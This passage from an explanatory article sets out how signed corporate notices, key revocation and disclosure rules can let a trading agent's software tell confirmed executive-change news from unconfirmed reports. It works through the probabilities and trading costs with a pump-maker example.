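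A stolen key is more dangerous than a stolen password in one respect, because software may act on a signed notice without any further check. Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. If a thief takes the pump maker's key on Monday night and the company revokes it at noon on Tuesday, every forgery that arrives in between will pass the signature check. C2PA's standard supports time-stamps from an outside authority, so a later check can show whether a notice was signed before or after the revocation.

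Requiring two signatures reduces the risk. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting each key, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.01%. The chances are not independent if both keys are on the same server. The finance chief shouldn't be one of the two required signers, because a finance chief who has just resigned may be unwilling or unable to sign.

The majority of news will remain unsigned for years, which limits what an agent can conclude from a missing signature. Let $g$ be the share of notices in a company's name that are genuine, and $s$ the share of genuine notices that the company signs. If no forger has the key, then

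$$\Pr(\text{genuine}\mid\text{unsigned})=\frac{g(1-s)}{g(1-s)+(1-g)}.$$

Suppose that 90% of corporate notices are genuine. If companies sign 99% of theirs, an unsigned notice has an 8.3% chance of being genuine. If they sign only 2%, the chance is 89.8%, so the agent learns almost nothing from a missing signature. Bloomberg's sender check had the same weakness because so few companies had registered.

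But $s$ can differ between companies. If the pump maker publicly commits to signing every notice and keeps to it, an unsigned notice in its name is immediately suspicious, whatever other companies do. The agent's software needs a record of which companies have made that commitment and from what date.

### A rule for executive changes

These points lead to a fairly simple rule for news that an executive has left, joined or changed jobs. Ordinary software outside the model should apply the rule, using the company's keys and EDGAR identifier, both stored in advance.

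| Evidence the software finds | Status | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A company notice with a valid signature, or the company's own EDGAR filing | Confirmed | Report it as fact and trade within normal limits |
| A signed company denial | Disputed | Report both sides and make no new trade on the story |
| Only unsigned reports, or reports signed by a news publisher | Unconfirmed | Name the source and trade only within the limit for unconfirmed news |
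| A notice in the company's name with an unknown, revoked or failed signature | Unconfirmed | Alert a person and look for the original |

The change must also appear in the signed text itself. If a model's summary of the pump maker's quarterly results mentions a resignation that the results do not, a valid signature on the results does not confirm it. The agent must never treat the lack of a notice as a denial, because the company may not have written one yet.

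The rule adds almost no delay to news that a company announces itself, because software can verify a signature in a fraction of a second, much faster than a journalist can reach a press office. The rule would also speed up denials. Vinci took almost an hour to post one on its website, but it could have issued a short signed denial within minutes, and agents could have acted on it at once.

The delay affects stories that journalists break first. US-listed companies generally have four business days to file notice of a finance chief's resignation. If the chief resigns on a Thursday, the filing may not appear until the following Wednesday. Many companies announce sooner, but the agent can't rely on that.

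Suppose the fund owns 200 pump-maker shares, which trade at $100. A newspaper reports a real resignation, and the price is $96 when the agent reads the story. By the time the company confirms it, the price is $91. Under the rule, with a $1,000 limit on unconfirmed news, the agent sells ten shares at $96 and the other 190 at $91. Waiting costs

$$190\times(\$96-\$91)=\$950.$$

If the story is false and the price returns to $100, the rule saves the fund $4 on each of those 190 shares, or $760. On average, the rule saves money only if fewer than about 44% of such stories are true. That seems likely for anonymous posts about executives. Reports from an established newspaper are probably true much more often, so the fund would lose money by applying the same limit to them. The fund could set a higher limit for publishers whose signatures it can verify and keep the $1,000 limit for everyone else.
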